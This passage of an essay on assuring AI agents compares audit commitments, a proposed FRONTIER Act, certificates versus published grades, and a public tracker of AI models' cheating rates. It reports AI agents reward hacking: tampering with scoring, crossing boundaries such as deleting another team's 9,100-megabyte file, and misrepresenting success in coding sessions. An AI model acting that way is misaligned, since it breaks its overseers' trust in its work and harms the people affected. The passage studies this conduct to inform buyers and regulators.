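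Anthropic has adopted some conditions of its own, expecting evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. By mid-October it was working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Using several evaluators is in line with the letter. But large consulting firms may struggle to meet the condition on other business, because they often help clients adopt AI companies' products. Readers of an Accenture assessment have reason to ask what other business Accenture does with Anthropic.

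The choice between an "auditor" and an "evaluator" also matters, because a purely diagnostic report from an evaluator could satisfy the accord. A few weeks of testing from outside or several months of testing inside the company could also satisfy it, though Brundage and colleagues would place these at different assurance levels. A signatory that keeps every promise will not have a certificate, though it may have a useful diagnosis.

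The accord also sets no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan notes. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report a year later. The report would go to a committee of the company's own board. The accord does not specify what the public will see, so outsiders may learn only that an audit took place. Anthropic says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but other signatories could keep theirs private.

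### The FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would turn some of these promises into legal duties for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It addresses catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The refund agent's vendor would have no duties under the bill unless it also developed models on that scale.

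The bill has not become law. Its text of 22 July 2026 has blanks for the bill number and the committee. At the end of September, Duball wrote that Congress was at an impasse over AI and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, developers would have until January 2028 to hire their first compliance auditors.

Those auditors would check every year whether a large developer follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The bill would still let the developer choose and pay the auditor, so the auditor would still want to keep the developer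 as a client.

Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would face a tougher review. A licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs after reviewing their methods, staff qualifications and independence from the AI industry.

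The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test that would be hard to apply. Suppose the benefits are worth $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. An IVO that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent would expect a loss of $50 billion and find the safeguards adequate, while one that puts it at 3 percent would expect a loss of $150 billion and find them inadequate. Neither could measure the probability well enough to prove the other wrong. The Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for assessments, and the value of an IVO's approval would depend mostly on those requirements.

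The bill's rules for revoking a licence are stronger than anything in the accord. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified did not have adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. It could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or it lost its independence. The risk of losing its licence for wrongly verifying a model helps to offset any pressure on an IVO to be lenient. But the bill has no matching penalty for demanding too much, so a cautious IVO might recommend a long list of unnecessary changes to protect itself.

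The bill would also let the Under Secretary set standards for how developers justify redactions in published reports, an issue that arose with METR's report on Anthropic.

In the table below, the last column covers the bill's rules for very large developers, who must also have the annual compliance audit.

| | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 | IEEE CertifAIEd | White House accord | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
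| Object | An agent that the vendor chooses | A service company's controls | A person, or an organisation's use of AI | A developer's safety controls | A developer's framework, governance and safeguards |
| Requirements | 51, in six areas | AICPA criteria, which the company meets with its own controls | Ethical criteria in four areas | The company's internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 | Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk, with detailed rules to follow |
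| Evidence | Attacks on the agent, plus an audit of practices and documents | The accountant's tests of controls | Assessment against the ethical criteria | Undefined | Tests and other methods from the IVO's approved plan |
| Assessor | AIUC and an audit firm that the vendor chooses | An accountant that the company chooses | An assessor in IEEE's programme | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires | A licensed IVO |
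| Decision | AIUC issues a certificate | The accountant gives an opinion in a report | IEEE certification | None required | The IVO reports whether safeguards are adequate |
| Surveillance | Tests at least every three months | None, though companies often repeat the examination yearly | Buyers should check the certificate's terms | Internal team and board committee, with no schedule for outside audits | Annual compliance audit |
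| Withdrawal | Certificate lapses after 12 months, or sooner without quarterly tests | No certificate to withdraw | Buyers should check the certificate's terms | No penalty announced | The Under Secretary can revoke the IVO's licence |

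## When is a published grade more useful than a certificate?

The vendor knows far more about the refund agent's quality than the buyer does. Certificates and published grades both address this problem, whether a grade is a single score or a profile of several.

In theory, vendors should publish their test results without being required to. The vendor with the best agent publishes to stand out. Buyers then assume that the remaining agents are worse, so the second-best vendor publishes too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. Economists call this unravelling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews why it often stops early. Testing costs money, buyers may not notice who has stayed silent, and publishing can intensify price competition. A seller with a good result may also fear having to publish a worse one later, which seems a real worry for a vendor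 that updates its agent every two weeks.

### What a pass mark hides

Suppose a certificate allows 12 wrong payments in 1,000 ordinary requests. Agent A makes 12 in its test and agent B makes 1, so both get the same certificate. At these rates, a shop with 5,000 requests a day and an average wrong refund of 50 euros would lose 3,000 euros a day with agent A and 250 with agent B, a difference of about a million euros a year. A retailer that sees only the certificates, and thinks either result equally likely for each agent, expects to lose 1,625 euros a day with either one, so it will pay B's vendor no more than A's. A third agent that makes 13 wrong payments gets no certificate, although it is almost as accurate as A.

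A certifier may profit from hiding these differences. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum, and can still capture much of the gain from trade. For example, suppose agents' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 euros a month, and buyers assume that an uncertified agent is worth nothing. If every agent gets the same certificate, buyers will pay the average value of 50 euros for each, so even the vendor of a worthless agent will pay almost 50 euros to be certified. If the certificate states exact values, the vendor of an agent worth 20 euros will pay at most 20.

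Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. However, later work reviewed by Dranove and Jin finds that competition also lets sellers shop around and publish only their best result. This can bias the published ratings even if every certifier is unbiased. The monopoly result is also weaker when sellers can improve their products. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that a certifier then has to reveal some information to give sellers a reason to invest. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, find that a certifier raises quality, but by less than full information would.

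### Why a bare pass can tell buyers more

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) defends pass-or-fail results even for a certifier that cares only about informing the public. Certification is usually voluntary, and a vendor with a mediocre agent will not pay to have its score published, but it may pay for a certificate that groups its agent with the best ones.

The table applies their model to agents whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, assuming that applying costs a vendor the value of 40 points of quality. The last column shows the root-mean-square gap between an agent's quality and buyers' estimate of it.

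| What the certifier publishes | Which agents apply | Typical error in buyers' beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 29 points |
| Exact scores | Those above 80 | 21 points |
| A pass at 50 | Those above 50 | 14 points |
| A pass at 40, and exact scores above 80 | Those above 40 | 10 points |

Exact scores work better than a bare pass if applying costs less than about 31 points, so cheaper testing strengthens the case for grades. Real labels fit the theory fairly well. Of the 174 voluntary environmental labels that Harbaugh and Rasmusen checked, only 5 gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory labels did.

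A pass also suits yes-or-no decisions. According to Dranove and Jin, many US insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without the industry's credential. A shop's purchasing department, an insurer or a regulator could likewise reject refund agents that lack a certificate.

Most importantly, a minimum standard can protect people who have no say in the purchase. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds saves the shop money, so an unscrupulous retailer could use published refusal rates to find one. If retailers had to buy certified agents, a certificate that limited wrong refusals would at least exclude the worst agents.

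The main advantage of a grade is that assessors can publish it without first justifying a pass mark. It also lets buyers with different needs reach different decisions, and it gives B's vendor a reason to keep improving. The best-known evidence on whether sellers respond this way comes from restaurants.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing a grade card after each restaurant inspection. A score of 90 or more earned an A, a score in the 80s a B, and a score in the 70s a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing the numerical score. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* combined inspection results with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Cities in the county made displaying the card compulsory at different times, so the study could compare compulsory display with voluntary display.

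Compulsory grade cards raised restaurants' hygiene scores by 5.3 percent, and voluntary cards raised them by 3.9 percent. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Customers evidently paid attention to the grades under compulsory display, since revenue rose by 5.7 percent at A restaurants and 0.7 percent at B restaurants, and fell by 1 percent at C restaurants.

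The most influential finding was that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California and with other digestive illnesses. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced this result but gave good reasons to doubt it. They extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had peaked in Southern California in 1994, just before the original data began. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling when the cards were introduced. When they applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

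The original method also assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but food-related illnesses fell there while the others rose. Once Ho and colleagues dropped this assumption and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect disappeared.

In a reply published with the reanalysis, Jin and Leslie accepted that the decline in admissions was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene across that region too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that admissions fell at once and equally across the region, although the county needed months to inspect more than 20,000 restaurants. The outbreak's main source appears to have been a single egg ranch, which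 later pasteurised its eggs. The outbreak explains the decline more convincingly than the cards do.

Grades may still affect health, since Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the better methods could miss even a substantial effect. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a later study that compared New York City with the rest of the state. The study's result is encouraging, but a comparison between two regions can have the same problem.

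The reanalysis did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. However, a higher score does not always mean a cleaner kitchen. Makofske's *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* notes a suspicious cluster of Los Angeles scores at exactly 90, the lowest A. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho has also found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. For AI agents, the restaurant evidence therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that sellers respond to published grades than to the claim that the public ends up safer.

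### Gray Swan's comparison of AI agents

On 1 December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, or reward hack. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

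The table gives selected results for the 20 models tested. The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
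| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The second retailer may reasonably infer that the models at the two ends of this table behave very differently on tasks like these. If the refund agent runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the retailer should ask the vendor what stops it from taking shortcuts. No certification scheme would have produced this information, because a developer is unlikely to apply for a certificate that reports a rate of 62.8 percent. Gray Swan tests new releases and publishes every result, so a developer can't keep a poor result private.

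The retailer should not read much into small differences in score. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. Whether its cheating mattered for refunds would depend on the scenario.

The table also gives little information about how often a refund agent will cheat in a shop. Gray Swan tested models on its own tasks, whereas the vendor adds instructions, tools and payment limits. Instructions alone can greatly change how often a model cheats. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that stricter instructions cut cheating on a set of cybersecurity tasks from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though they increased it in four models.

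A developer's good result may not carry over to its other models or to other tests. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates from its cybersecurity tests of five earlier models. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that OpenAI's three models attempted to cheat in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs and Anthropic's two in 7.8 and 9.1 percent. The two companies were therefore in the opposite order. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

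*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives one reason to care about these scores even if the tasks are trivial. It seems sensible to treat a high cheating rate as a warning about more serious situations, but a low rate is weaker evidence of safety in those situations, especially if the model can recognise a test.

Graders can have conflicts of interest too. The tracker's changelog lists a "Meta credit" on the cheating benchmark and results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which appears to be Gray Swan's own product. Neither shows bias, but a buyer should read the tracker's independence policy before relying on a close comparison.

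### Problems that affect both

People can read too much into a certificate or a grade. Visitors probably trusted TRUSTe's seal more than it deserved, and diners can make a similar mistake with a restaurant's A grade. A San Diego official told NBC San Diego that the A grades issued there are "not analogous to the grades issued in school" and show only that a restaurant met the standard. A ranking can also mislead, because the top agent may only be the best of a poor group.

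Grades and certificates also both encourage sellers to improve whatever the test measures. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that published death rates led hospitals to avoid the sickest patients. A refund agent could similarly lower its error rate by handing every difficult customer to an employee. A pass mark creates this temptation mainly for vendors whose agents score close to it, while a detailed grade creates it for all vendors. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder to train a model on them, but developers can still neglect whatever the tracker leaves out.

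Certification is usually harder on small developers, because they have fewer customers to spread its cost over. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim warn that certification can make the market for uncertified goods collapse. When good vendors that can afford a certificate leave that market, buyers think worse of those that remain, including good vendors that could not pay. A published grade that the tester pays for saves the vendor the fee, but a tracker of frontier models will not include a small vendor's refund agent, and buyers may take the agent's absence as a bad sign.

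### A minimum with a profile above it

Los Angeles County combined a pass mark with published grades, closing a restaurant after two consecutive scores below 60 and grading the rest. For the refund agent, a certificate could cover the 200-euro limit, employee approvals, complete records and a maximum rate of wrong refusals. A published profile could then show how far the agent exceeds the minimum and how it does on things that have no pass mark, such as unnecessary handovers or mistakes in Polish.

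A profile would serve buyers better than a single overall grade. In a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Leslie doubts that a standard rating would work as well for health insurers as it did for restaurants, because some customers want the lowest price and others want the best care at any price. Similarly, a retailer with many Polish customers may care most about an AI system's results in Polish, which another retailer would ignore.

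The profile should include the uncertainty in each result. Version 4.2 made 9 wrong payments in 1,000, which is consistent with a true error rate between about 0.4 and 1.7 percent, so a competitor that made 12 could easily be the better agent. Broad bands would discourage buyers from comparing such numbers too closely, but scores could cluster at the edges of the bands, as they did at 90 in Los Angeles.

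A full profile could also drive away the mediocre vendors that a simple pass attracts. To avoid this in voluntary schemes, the last row of Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model suggests publishing exact scores only for agents well above the minimum. Alternatively, an online marketplace could require both the certificate and the profile from every vendor, and pay for small vendors' tests.

Published grades can come before minimum standards. The United States required the disclosure of cars' rollover risks under a law of 2000, and Dranove and Jin credit this disclosure with encouraging the minimum standards that followed under a law of 2005. The same order would suit AI models' cheating rates, for which nobody can yet justify a limit. Comparing several years of published results with what the same models did in real use could show where a limit would prevent harm. Zhang (2026) has begun to collect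 evidence from real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 coding sessions.
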